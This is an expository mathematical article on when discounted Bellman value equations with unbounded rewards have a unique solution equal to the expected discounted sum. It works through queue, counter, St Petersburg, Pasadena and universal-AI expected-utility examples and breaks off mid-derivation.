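# Discounted value equations with unbounded rewards: when they define one utility function and when they fail

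## The value equation and the case of bounded rewards

A value equation sets the utility of a state equal to the immediate reward there plus the discounted expected utility of the next state. Economists use such equations to value firms and to model saving, and operations researchers use them to manage queues and inventories. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, consists of methods for solving them approximately. Most of this literature calls them Bellman equations, after Richard Bellman, who developed the theory in the 1950s. If the rewards stay between fixed limits, the equation has exactly one bounded solution, which is the expected discounted total of all future rewards. Without such limits, the equation may have no finite solution, or many, or a solution that differs from that total.

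### States, rewards and two definitions of utility

A state s describes everything about the present that is relevant to the future. From s, the system moves to a random next state s′. The transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each s′, depend only on s, so the sequence of states X₀, X₁, X₂, … is a Markov chain. Each visit to s brings a reward r(s), and a cost counts as a negative reward. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward n steps ahead worth γⁿ times the same reward now. It can represent impatience, the effect of an interest rate, or the chance that the process survives to the next step.

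In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) stated the version with choices and finitely many states. Someone observes the state periodically, say once a day, and picks an action. The state and action together determine that day's income and the probabilities of the next state. A policy assigns an action to each state. Under a fixed policy, the process is a Markov chain with one reward per state.

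*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a machine that is either good or worn as its worked example. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and leaves it worn next period with probability 0.5. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacing either one costs 0.5 and yields a good machine for certain. Under the policy "keep a good machine, replace a worn one", the rewards are r(good) = 1 and r(worn) = −0.5.

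How much is it worth to start with a good machine? One answer is the discounted sum, the average over all possible futures of the discounted rewards along the way:

V(s) = E[r(X₀) + γr(X₁) + γ²r(X₂) + …], starting from X₀ = s.

Another answer is the value at "good" of a function V that satisfies the value equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)] for every state s.

Textbooks often move between the discounted sum and the value equation without comment, which does no harm when rewards are bounded. But the sum is a calculation that may or may not converge, while the equation is a condition on an unknown function, and there may be no function that satisfies it. QuantEcon's *Nonlinear Valuation*, a chapter of an online textbook on dynamic programming, illustrates this with the equation V = V + 1, which no finite V satisfies. This is the value equation for a single state with a reward of 1 and no discounting.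 With a reward of 0, it becomes V = V, which every number satisfies.

### From the sum to the equation

The step from the sum to the equation takes three lines, and QuantEcon's *Prelude* carries it out for a firm with random profits. Separate the first reward, which is certain because the current state is known, and take one factor of γ out of everything else:

V(s) = r(s) + γE[r(X₁) + γr(X₂) + γ²r(X₃) + …].

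The law of iterated expectations lets us compute the remaining expectation in two stages, first for each possible value of X₁ and then as an average over those values. Since the distribution of the chain's future depends only on its current state, the inner expectation given X₁ = s′ is V(s′), the expected discounted sum starting from s′. This gives V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)].

The derivation assumes that the sum has a finite expectation. If the sum is infinite, the equation can reduce to ∞ = ∞, which does not determine V. If large positive and large negative rewards mix, the sum may be undefined. The derivation also shows only that a finite discounted sum solves the equation, not that it is the only solution.

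### One bounded solution

Suppose there is a number R with |r(s)| ≤ R in every state. The absolute value of the discounted sum is then at most R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R/(1−γ). So the sum exists, is bounded, and solves the equation. It remains to show that no other bounded function solves it.

Write T for the operator that takes a candidate function V and returns the right-hand side of the equation:

(TV)(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)].

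A solution is a fixed point of T, a function with TV = V. Measure the distance between two bounded functions V and W by their largest difference over all states, ‖V − W‖. (With infinitely many states there may be no single largest difference, and ‖V − W‖ is then the smallest number that none of the differences exceeds. Mathematicians call this the supremum norm.)

T turns bounded functions into bounded functions: if |V| ≤ M everywhere, then |TV| ≤ R + γM everywhere. Apply T to two candidates and subtract, and the rewards cancel:

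(TV)(s) − (TW)(s) = γE[V(s′) − W(s′)].

An average of differences cannot exceed the largest difference, so ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖. Each application of T therefore multiplies the distance between any two candidates by at most γ, which makes T a contraction.

The equation therefore has at most one bounded solution. If V and W are both bounded solutions, then TV = V and TW = W, so ‖V − W‖ = ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖. Since γ < 1, ‖V − W‖ must be zero, so V = W.

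The Banach fixed-point theorem proves that a solution exists without using the discounted sum. Applying T repeatedly to any bounded V₀ gives V₁, V₂, and so on. Each step is at most γ times as long as the one before, so the distance from Vₖ to any later iterate is at most γᵏ‖V₁ − V₀‖/(1−γ). The iterates therefore form a Cauchy sequence, and they converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged. Convergence relies on completeness, which means that every Cauchy sequence of bounded functions in this norm has a bounded function as its limit. Rawat shows why the theorem needs completeness with the example of halving on the numbers above 0 and up to 1. Halving is a contraction on this set but has no fixed point there, because repeated halving converges to 0, which is not in the set.

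The equation also bounds the solution. Since V = TV, we have ‖V‖ ≤ R + γ‖V‖, so ‖V‖ ≤ R/(1−γ).

Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2020) credit this method mainly to Blackwell's papers of 1962 and 1965, and describe it as standard training for graduate students in economics. Bertsekas, in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, traces discounted problems with bounded costs to Bellman and Shapley in the 1950s, and the general contraction model to Denardo in 1967. The proof also works for the equation with a maximum over actions, because the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions.

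On an infinite set of states, the theorem rules out a second bounded solution but does not rule out unbounded solutions, even when the rewards are bounded.

### Finitely many states

On a finite set every real-valued function is bounded, so that gap closes and the equation has exactly one solution of any kind. Linear algebra gives the same result. List the values in a vector V, the rewards in a vector r and the transition probabilities in a square matrix P with one row per current state. The value equation becomes V = r + γPV, or

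(I − γP)V = r,

where I is the identity matrix. To see that I − γP has an inverse, suppose it sends some vector x to zero. Then x = γPx. Each row of P takes an average, so the largest entry of x in absolute value is at most γ times itself, which forces x = 0. A square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero is invertible. QuantEcon's *Markov Dynamics* expands the inverse as I + γP + γ²P² + …, and since Pᵏr lists the expected rewards k steps ahead, the solution (I − γP)⁻¹r is the discounted sum once more.

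For the machine, with γ = 0.9 and the policy of replacing it when worn, the two equations are:

V(good) = 1 + 0.45·V(good) + 0.45·V(worn)

V(worn) = −0.5 + 0.9·V(good)

Substituting the second line into the first gives 0.145·V(good) = 0.775, so V(good) ≈ 5.34 and V(worn) ≈ 4.31. Both are well within the bound R/(1−γ) = 10. If the owner never replaces the machine, a worn one is worth 0.2/(1−0.9) = 2 and a good one about 3.45.

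Each row of the inverse matrix gives the discounted number of periods the machine spends in each state, and every row adds up to 10. The row for a machine that starts out good is roughly (6.90, 3.10), with good periods first and worn periods second. Multiplying by the rewards gives 6.90 × 1 − 3.10 × 0.5, which comes to 5.34 with unrounded entries. Adding up the discounted rewards term by term is slow at this discount factor. By Rawat's figures, the terms through the tenth step ahead total only 3.78 for a good machine and 2.74 for a worn one.

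### The customer chain

Now consider a business whose state is its number of customers n, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on without limit. Each customer pays 1 per step, so r(n) = n. At each step n rises by one with probability 0.25 and otherwise falls by one, except that an empty business which gains no customer stays at 0. The discount factor is 0.9. This is the customer chain, and its value equation is:

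V(n) = n + 0.9·[0.25·V(n+1) + 0.75·V(n−1)] for n ≥ 1

V(0) = 0.9·[0.25·V(1) + 0.75·V(0)]

The discounting and the transition probabilities meet the proof's requirements, but the assumption |r| ≤ R fails because no number R is at least as large as every n. Applying T to the zero function gives V(n) = n, which is already unbounded, and applying it again gives 1.9n − 0.45 for n ≥ 1. Since T no longer maps bounded functions to bounded functions, the Banach theorem does not apply on the space of bounded functions. The rewards still cancel in TV − TW, so two solutions whose difference is bounded must be equal. But two unbounded functions can be infinitely far apart in the largest-difference norm, and then the inequality ‖V − W‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖ becomes ∞ ≤ ∞, which does not rule out a second solution.

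This matters even though the chain rarely has many customers. It drifts downward by half a customer per step on average, and in the long run it has ten or more customers in about one step out of 59,000. Capping the number of customers at some large N makes the state space finite and restores the unique solution. But the bound on that solution is 10N, which grows without limit as N rises, so the finite theory alone does not settle what happens without a cap.

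Harrison's early replacement for the bounded-reward assumption, in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (1972), does cover the customer chain. It allows rewards of any size, provided that the expected next reward minus the current one stays within fixed limits. In the customer chain, this difference is −0.5 from every n ≥ 1 and 0.25 from n = 0.

### Where unbounded rewards arise

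Queues are the models most similar to the customer chain. Kanavetas, Koopmans and Spieksma (2026), in *The Value of Temporary Control for the M/M/1 Queue*, study a single server with random arrivals and service times, and charge a holding cost for the customers present. They assume this cost is convex, never falls as the queue grows, and has no upper limit. Without control, their queue in discrete time also moves up or down by one or stays the same. A capped cost would be a strange model of waiting, since beyond some length a longer queue would add no cost.

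Engineers meet the same difficulty with quadratic costs. A controller tries to hold a quantity x near zero, and the cost is proportional to x². In the simplest case, the next state is ax plus noise with mean zero and variance σ², and the cost per step, including the cost of control, is cx². *ExactVariance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* (2026) gives the expected discounted cost for states with many coordinates under a policy that keeps the system stable. With one coordinate, the formula is V(x) = px² + q, where p = c + γa²p and q = γpσ²/(1−γ). Both the cost and the value are unbounded, but the equation is still easy to solve by hand.

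Economists often use log c as the utility of consuming an amount c. It grows without limit as c rises and falls to minus infinity as c approaches zero. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below* (2019) calls rewards that are unbounded below a long-standing stumbling block, because Blackwell's contraction argument fails for them. Profits can also be unbounded. The firm in QuantEcon's *Prelude* earns exp(x), where x follows a random process that can in principle reach any real number. The example fits the bounded theory only because a finite grid replaces that process.

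### What a user must check, in order

With unbounded rewards, three conclusions that follow together in the bounded case need separate arguments: that the discounted sum exists, that a given solution of the value equation equals this sum, and that the solution is the only one in a stated class of functions.

Existence has to come first because the equation can have a finite solution even when the sum is infinite. For the quadratic cost with a = 2, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and no noise, the state doubles and the cost quadruples at each step. The discounted cost therefore grows by a factor of 3.6 per step, and the total is infinite from any x other than 0. Yet p = 1 + 3.6p has the solution p ≈ −0.38, and V(x) = px² satisfies the value equation. The error is easy to spot here because positive costs cannot have a negative total, but it might not be in a larger model solved numerically.

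Substituting the equation into itself n times expresses the solution V as the first n terms of the sum plus a remainder, γⁿE[V(Xₙ)]. If the sum exists, V equals it exactly when this remainder tends to zero, which is called the transversality condition. A bounded V always satisfies this condition.

Uniqueness always refers to a class of functions. For bounded rewards, the class is the bounded functions. For unbounded rewards, it may be the functions that grow no faster than a chosen weight, as in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023). Any solution found inside the class must be the right one, so the user doesn't have to check each candidate separately. Without a class, there can be many solutions. In *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, You, Molu and Abraham (2025) count the solutions for linear systems with quadratic costs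 when the controller chooses the cost-minimizing action. Under standard conditions, they find at least 2 solutions when the state has one coordinate, 6 when it has two and 20 when it has three. In each case, only one solution keeps the system stable.

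## Checking that the expected discounted sum exists

The expected discounted sum adds rewards over time and averages over possible futures. The order of these two operations doesn't matter when rewards are bounded, but with unbounded rewards the two orders can give different numbers, and sometimes neither gives a number.

### The absolute-value test

The basic test ignores the signs of the rewards. Starting from X₀ = s, compute

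A(s) = E[|r(X₀)| + γ|r(X₁)| + γ²|r(X₂)| + …].

If A(s) is finite, the discounted sum from s exists and is finite. Non-negative numbers have the same total in any order, so A(s) also equals the sum of the terms γᵗE|r(Xₜ)|. We can therefore show that A(s) is finite by bounding the expected size of the reward at each date.

A finite A(s) allows the same exchange for the rewards themselves, signs included. Along almost every path the discounted rewards add up to a finite total, because otherwise the average A(s) would be infinite. The running totals along a path are also never larger in size than that path's total of absolute values, which has a finite average. Under these conditions the dominated convergence theorem lets the expectation and the infinite sum change places:

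E[Σ γᵗr(Xₜ)] = Σ γᵗE[r(Xₜ)].

The customer chain passes the test. From any state, the expected number of customers rises by at most 0.25 per step, so a chain that starts with n customers has an expected number of at most n + 0.25t after t steps. Discounting at 0.9 and summing gives A(n) ≤ 10n + 22.5. The same argument works for any non-negative rewards that meet Harrison's condition, because a limit on the expected change per step keeps expected rewards from growing faster than linearly in time. Weight functions extend the argument to expected rewards that grow faster.

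When A(s) is infinite, the expected discounted sum can differ from the sum of the expected discounted rewards. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin until his first win, with stakes whose discounted sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each bet is fair, so the expected reward at every date is 0, and the sum of these expectations is 0. But he eventually wins with probability one, and the discounted value of his winning bet exceeds that of all his earlier losses combined by 1. The discounted sum is therefore 1 on almost every path, and so its expectation is also 1. This example fails the test because the bet of discounted size 2ᵗ takes place with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so every date adds 1 to A(s).

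"Expected discounted utility" can refer to either order. In *An approximation approach to dynamic programming with unbounded returns*, Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024) define it as the limit of expected totals over longer and longer horizons. This definition would value the gambler's bets at 0. They avoid the conflict by studying only returns bounded on at least one side.

### Rewards of one sign and of both

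If no reward is negative, the expected discounted sum V(s) is well defined even when the test fails, though it may be ∞. The running totals along each path never decrease, so every path has a finite or infinite total. The monotone convergence theorem then lets us exchange the sum and the expectation, whether or not the result is finite. If no reward is positive, the same holds with −∞ in place of ∞.

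When rewards have both signs, let P(s) be the expected discounted sum of the positive rewards and N(s) the expected discounted sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, so that A(s) = P(s) + N(s). If both are finite, the expected discounted sum of all rewards is P(s) − N(s). If only P(s) is infinite, it is +∞, and if only N(s) is infinite, it is −∞. If both are infinite, it is undefined, because ∞ − ∞ has no value. The gambler's bets fall into this last case, which is why one order of calculation could give 0 and another 1.

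### A counter with growing rewards

Take a counter that starts at 0, rises by one at each step and pays gⁿ in state n. Nothing is random, so the only difficulty is the growth of the rewards. The value equation is V(n) = gⁿ + γV(n+1), and the discounted sum from n is

gⁿ·(1 + γg + (γg)² + …).

With γ = 0.9 and g = 1.1, the ratio γg is 0.99, and the series converges to gⁿ/(1−γg), which gives V(0) = 100. With g = 1.12, the ratio is 1.008, so each discounted reward is larger than the one before and the sum is infinite. The sum is finite only when g < 1/γ, which is about 1.111 here.

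A short simulation would not show that the sum converges when g = 1.1 and diverges when g = 1.12. The first 100 terms add up to about 63 in the first case and about 152 in the second. After 1,000 terms, the first total is just below 100 and the second is over 360,000.

The formula gⁿ/(1−γg) nevertheless solves the value equation on both sides of the line, as substitution confirms:

gⁿ + γ·gⁿ⁺¹/(1−γg) = gⁿ/(1−γg).

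At g = 1.12 the formula gives V(0) = −125, although every reward is positive. It also gives a number when the running totals oscillate. If g = −1/0.9, the discounted rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so their running totals alternate between 1 and 0, but the formula gives 0.5. Bloise and colleagues cite the possibility of a series that neither converges nor diverges to infinity as one reason discounted utility may be undefined when returns are unbounded in both directions.

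On this chain a finite solution exists whatever the rewards are. Rearranging the equation gives

V(n+1) = (V(n) − r(n))/γ.

Any choice of V(0) determines V(1), V(2) and all later values, because each state's equation adds only one new unknown, the value of the next state. The equations therefore have a finite solution whether or not the discounted sum converges.

If all rewards are non-negative and the equation has a finite, non-negative solution V, then the expected discounted sum from state s is finite and at most V(s). This is because the remainder γⁿE[V(Xₙ)] is non-negative, so the expected sum of the first n discounted rewards is at most V(s) for every n. For rewards of both signs, one can apply the same check with |r| in place of r.

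At g = 1.12, every solution must turn negative at some state. If V(0) = 200, the values are positive through state 119 and negative from state 120 on, so solving the equation for only the first hundred states would not reveal the problem.

### An infinite expectation after one step

The St Petersburg game produces an infinite value in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. In the modern version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ᵏ if that takes k flips. The chance of winning no more than 4 is 3/4, but the expected prize is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

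To make this a Markov chain, let a state s with no reward of its own lead to prize state k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Prize state k pays 2ᵏ and leads to a final state that pays nothing forever. In the final state the equation is V = 0.9V, whose only finite solution is 0. This forces the value of prize state k to be 2ᵏ, and the equation at s becomes

V(s) = 0.9·(½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + …) = 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + … = ∞.

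In the counter example, we could always satisfy an equation by adjusting the next value, but here the equations for the prize states determine those states' values, so there is no finite solution.

Discounting does not make the expected sum finite here, because all the prizes arrive at the same date and shrink by the same factor. If each flip took one step and the prize were paid when heads came up, prize k would be k steps away and the expected discounted sum would be 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9.

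Putting the game far in the future or making it unlikely does not help either. If a state leads to s with probability p after d steps, its value includes 0.9ᵈ·p·∞, which is still infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hájek and Smithson with calling the paradox contagious for this reason. Measuring rewards in utility instead of money, with each extra coin worth less than the one before, solves only the original game. Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes can offset the falling value of money and make the expectation infinite again.

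Capping the prizes makes the value finite, but the value then depends on the cap. If no prize can exceed 2ᵐ, the value of s is 0.9·(m+1). A cap of 2²⁰, slightly over a million, gives 18.9, and each doubling of the cap adds another 0.9. A single computer run with that cap would return 18.9 without any numerical trouble.

### An expectation that depends on the order of summation

Now let some of the prizes be losses. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced, prize state k pays 2ᵏ/k when k is odd and costs 2ᵏ/k when k is even. The probabilities are still 2⁻ᵏ, so the expected prize is

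1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order the series converges to ln 2, about 0.69. Repeatedly taking one positive term and then two negative ones still uses every term exactly once, but gives half that total, about 0.35. By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, reordering the terms can give any total, including +∞ and −∞. The positive terms sum to +∞ and the negative terms to −∞, so this is another case of ∞ − ∞. Discounting by one step reduces 0.69 to 0.62 and 0.35 to 0.31, so the total still depends on the order.

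The game's value shouldn't depend on the order in which its payoffs are added, even if the coin flips suggest a natural order, from the first flip onwards. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, which someone drops and picks up in a different order without changing the game. The order is even more clearly irrelevant for a Markov chain, where the numbering of the possible next states is arbitrary. At the state that leads to these prizes, E[V(s′)] is undefined, and so is the right-hand side of the value equation.

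Easwaran proposed ln 2 as the game's value for a different reason. The average payoff over many plays is very likely to be close to ln 2. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that this relies on ignoring outcomes of very small probability. Ignoring only the largest losses in the averaged game would make its expectation +∞, and ignoring only the largest gains would make it −∞. The average also does not converge as play continues, because with probability one it eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. But they show that if an agent's utility is a bounded, continuous and strictly increasing function of money, the price the agent puts on the average payoff approaches ln 2 as the number of plays grows. This result concerns an average over many games, so it does not supply the missing value for a state that the process may visit once.

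The same difficulty arises even without a series to reorder. Suppose the next reward has the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero with density 1/(π(1+v²)). Its tails are so heavy that the positive half contributes +∞ to the expectation and the negative half −∞, which leaves the mean undefined. Cutting the distribution off at −M and M gives zero by symmetry, but cutting it off at −M and 2M gives about 0.22 for large M.

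*The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) presents both games as possible models of how much total value humanity's future will contain. Any positive probability of a Pasadena game leaves the whole expectation undefined, but Wilkinson doubts that a reasonable person must give it positive probability. He argues that giving some probability to every possible outcome is a weaker commitment than giving some to every possible distribution over outcomes.

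### Unbounded utility over all computable environments

Some theories of learning do require such a commitment. They describe an agent that does not know how its environment works and gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a perception from its environment. A utility function assigns a number to each infinite sequence of perceptions.

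De Blanc assumes that every computable environment has positive prior probability, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from any such environment's description. He also assumes that for any utility target, there is a finite string of perceptions after which a program can certify that the utility will reach the target whatever comes next.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined.

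The proof constructs environments whose utility is large enough to offset their low probability. A program can reach any target utility by searching through strings of perceptions until it finds one with a suitable certificate. In a list of all programs, let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs before halting. For infinitely many j, B(j) exceeds any given computable function of j. For each j, one environment runs the program that outputs B(j) and then feeds the agent perceptions worth at least that much, whatever the agent does. Because the lower bound on the prior is computable, the probabilities of these environments cannot always shrink fast enough to offset their utilities. Infinitely many of them therefore contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge.

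The problem remains after the agent gains experience. The construction can start from any perceptions the agent has already had, and environments that were certain to produce those perceptions do not lose probability when the agent updates on them.

The short note *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a more concrete version. In its example, programs reproduce everything observed so far and then simulate f(m) happy lives, where f grows extremely fast. Specifying m takes only about log m extra bits, so under a prior that halves with each bit of program length, a program's probability falls roughly as 1/m. The sum of f(m)/m diverges.

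De Blanc thinks his most philosophically questionable assumption may be that utility depends on perceptions. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem doesn't cover utilities that depend on hidden facts, though its conclusion may still hold for them. In the note, for example, the happy lives are not the agent's perceptions, but the expectation still diverges if value grows in proportion to the number of lives.

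The computable lower bound on the prior is more open to doubt, because the proof depends on it to keep the probabilities from falling too fast. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* calls the result an artifact of this requirement. The bound must assign a number to every program, though no general method can tell which programs describe a working environment. Without this bound, the prior could make high-utility environments improbable enough for the sum to converge. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* favours a prior of roughly this kind, with one penalty for complexity and another for scenarios where the agent has enormous influence. Such a penalty avoids de Blanc's argument only if it leaves the prior without a computable lower bound.

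If a prior passes the absolute-value test, so does the posterior after any evidence of positive probability. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* proves this in one line by showing that, after evidence of probability p, the expected absolute utility is at most its earlier value divided by p.

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread reads the 2009 theorem as an argument for time discounting, since de Blanc does not assume any. Discounting makes the total bounded when each step's reward is bounded. But if a single reward can be arbitrarily large, one early reward can push the discounted total past any target. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), which preceded the 2009 result, has no time steps. Its agent chooses one input and receives one output, and a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only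 if the function is bounded.

De Blanc lists other ways to get a finite expected utility besides using a utility that does not depend on perceptions. One could restrict the set of environments, or use an uncomputable utility such as the length of the shortest program that generates the perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expectation. He suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest choice.

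*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) in effect makes that choice for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that weights all computable environments by their simplicity. The paper replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility, meaning one that a long enough stretch of history determines as closely as one likes. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, every continuous utility is bounded. Finiteness alone would not be enough. If the only perceptions are 0 and 1, a utility equal to the number of 1s before the first 0 has no upper limit. Continuity excludes this utility, because after any run of 1s the final count could still be arbitrarily higher.

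## Extra solutions and how to rule them out

Suppose the policy is fixed and the absolute-value test succeeds from every state. Then the discounted sum, written V*, is finite and solves the value equation, but other finite functions may solve it too.

### The difference between two solutions

Let V and W be two finite solutions and let h = V − W. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves

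h(s) = γE[h(s′)] for every state s.

Conversely, adding any such function h to a solution gives another solution. The solutions are therefore exactly the functions V* + h, where h satisfies this equation. Their number depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, not on the rewards.

The zero function always satisfies the equation for h. If some other h does, then so does every multiple αh, so the value equation has either one finite solution or infinitely many. (You and colleagues could count separate solutions for their linear systems because their controller chooses actions. The maximum or minimum over actions makes the equation nonlinear, and the subtraction no longer works.)

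Without discounting, the condition would be h(s) = E[h(s′)], and functions that satisfy it are called harmonic. *Solution Representations for Poisson's Equation* uses them in the same way to study uniqueness in undiscounted problems. Every constant function is harmonic, so a solution to an undiscounted problem is at best unique up to an added constant. Discounting rules out adding a nonzero constant c, because c would have to equal γc.

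A nonzero h must also be unbounded. Suppose h(s) = c > 0. Then the average of h over the next states is c/γ, so at least one possible next state has h ≥ c/γ. The same argument from that state gives a later state with h ≥ c/γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, h grows by at least 11% per step along some path. If c is negative, h falls without limit in the same way.

### A chain with no rewards

Kamihigashi (2013), in *An Order-Theoretic Approach to Dynamic Programming*, gives the simplest example of extra solutions. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each state leads to the next with certainty, and every reward is zero. The discounted sum is obviously zero. The value equation is

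V(i) = γV(i+1),

and the function V(i) = αγ⁻ⁱ satisfies it for every number α, since γ·αγ⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = αγ⁻ⁱ. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, this solution assigns a value of 1 to state 0, about 2.9 to state 10 and about 37,600 to state 100, although nobody ever receives anything.

The equation has extra solutions even though the rewards are constant, and therefore bounded. Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2020), in *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*, use the same chain and point out that zero is the only bounded solution, as the contraction theorem implies. The others appear only when we allow unbounded functions as candidates.

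With bounded rewards, we can exclude such functions from consideration. Kamihigashi's *Elementary Results on Solutions to the Bellman Equation of Dynamic Programming* (2013) shows that if every reward lies between a and b, the equation has exactly one solution between a/(1−γ) and b/(1−γ), without assuming that rewards or transitions are continuous. With unbounded rewards, excluding them could also exclude the correct solution. In the customer chain, V* is unbounded, because the first payment alone is n and so V*(n) is at least n. We therefore have to allow some unbounded functions, and the difficulty is allowing V* without also allowing V* + h. Bloise and colleagues attribute spurious solutions to a function space that is too large.

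The gap between the two can be narrow. Take the counter that pays 1.1ⁿ in state n, with γ = 0.9. Its transitions are the same as in Kamihigashi's example, so its solutions are

V(n) = 100·1.1ⁿ + α·(1/0.9)ⁿ.

The first term is the discounted sum, which grows by 10% per state. The second is the extra term, which grows by about 11.1% per state. With α = 1, the extra term is 1% of the discounted sum at state 0, and the two become equal only around state 458, so a plot of this solution's first fifty values would not reveal the problem.

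### The remainder after n steps

The transversality condition is a more reliable test. To prove it, substitute the equation into itself n times:

V(s) = E[r(X₀) + γr(X₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹r(Xₙ₋₁)] + γⁿE[V(Xₙ)].

This step requires |V(Xₙ)| to have a finite expectation at every date, which is automatic when each state has only finitely many possible successors. The right-hand side is the value of a process that stops after n steps and gives a final reward of V(Xₙ). The candidate solution V determines the size of that reward, so a large enough final reward can account for the value V assigns at the start.

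The left-hand side does not depend on n. On the right, the expected rewards tend to V*(s) as n grows, because the absolute-value test guarantees that the series converges. The remainder must therefore converge as well, and its limit is

lim γⁿE[V(Xₙ)] = V(s) − V*(s).

So V(s) equals the discounted sum if and only if the remainder tends to zero, which is the transversality condition. A solution that fails this condition differs from the discounted sum by the limit of the remainder.

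Splitting V into V* + h shows where the error comes from. The remainder of V* is the expected discounted reward from step n onwards. This is the tail of a convergent series and tends to zero. For h, applying h = γE[h(s′)] repeatedly gives

γⁿE[h(Xₙ)] = h(s) for every n.

The discounted expectation of h never shrinks. In the chain without rewards, the process has only one possible path, which leads from state i to state i + n after n steps. The discounted value of h is therefore γⁿ·αγ⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ⁿ⁾ = αγ⁻ⁱ for every n. As Kamihigashi notes, this tends to zero only if α = 0.

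The remainder has to vanish from every starting state. For example, in a symmetric random walk on all the integers with γ = 0.9, the function h(n) = 1.595ⁿ − 1.595⁻ⁿ (1.595 is rounded) satisfies the equation for h and is zero at n = 0. The remainder of V* + h therefore vanishes from state 0, and V* + h gives the right value there, but it is wrong at every other state.

Bounding the growth of V is often enough, without computing the remainder exactly. If |V(n)| ≤ a + bn in the customer chain, then the remainder after t steps is at most 0.9ᵗ·(a + b(n + 0.25t)), because the expected number of customers rises by at most 0.25 per step. This bound tends to zero as t grows, so any solution that grows at most linearly in n is the discounted sum.

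With a fixed policy, the transversality condition identifies the correct solution. When a decision-maker chooses the actions, the remainder also depends on those choices. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2020) observes that the equation may have a continuum of finite solutions on an infinite state space even when γ < 1, and that the question of which one is the value function is mostly open. It cites *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for a Solution of the Bellman Equation* (Kamihigashi and Le Van, 2015), which gives a general criterion for problems with additive rewards and an arbitrary set of states. Rewards that are unbounded below also require replacing the single limit with separate conditions from above and below.

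### Extra solutions as bubbles

Economists know the function h from the theory of asset prices. In *Lecture 9* (Moll, 2023), which covers speculative bubbles, the owner of a house receives a rent yₜ in period t and can sell the house in the next period. Ruling out an easy profit from buying and reselling requires

pₜ = yₜ + γpₜ₊₁.

This is the value equation with time as the state. One solution is the discounted total of future rents, which economists call the fundamental value. The general solution adds a term cγ⁻ᵗ for any constant c. Moll identifies this term as the bubble. If the house yields no rent, the bubble is the whole price.

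With γ = 0.9, someone who pays an extra 90 for the bubble this year needs an extra 100 next year to make up for the wait. The next buyer needs about 111 the year after, and so on. Each purchase makes sense given the expected resale price, but no rent ever justifies the extra payment. The discounted size of the bubble stays at 90, just as γⁿE[h(Xₙ)] stays at h(s).

Diba and Grossman (*The Theory of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices*, 1988) study shares held by risk-averse investors. Their linear equation holds for the price multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, the value to the investor of having slightly more to spend. They too separate the bubble from the part of the price that reflects dividends.

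A solution to the value equation can contain a bubble, meaning value beyond the discounted sum of rewards. A bubble in a market price can be real because a buyer may pay it, but a bubble in a utility function is a mistake because the discounted sum defines the utility. Bloise and colleagues use a model of saving in which unspent wealth grows by a factor of 1/γ per period. A saver who never spends gets zero utility in every period, so the discounted sum is zero. But V(x) = cx, where x is wealth, also satisfies the value equation for any c, since γ·c·(x/γ) = cx. When c > 0, this solution assigns utility to wealth that she will never spend.

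### Solving the customer chain

The customer chain shows how to separate the right solution from the bubbles when the transitions are random. Its value equation for n ≥ 1 is

V(n) = n + 0.9·[0.25·V(n+1) + 0.75·V(n−1)].

A straight line V(n) = an + b satisfies this equation if 0.1a = 1 and 0.1b = −0.45a, so a = 10 and b = −45. The line 10n − 45 is the value the business would have if n could fall below zero and it lost 1 per step for each customer below zero. The number of customers would then fall forever, by an average of 0.5 per step.

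Next find the functions that we can add to this line. Trying λⁿ in h(n) = 0.9·[0.25·h(n+1) + 0.75·h(n−1)] leads to the quadratic equation

0.225λ² − λ + 0.675 = 0,

whose roots are about 0.83 and 3.61. Every solution for n ≥ 1 therefore has the form

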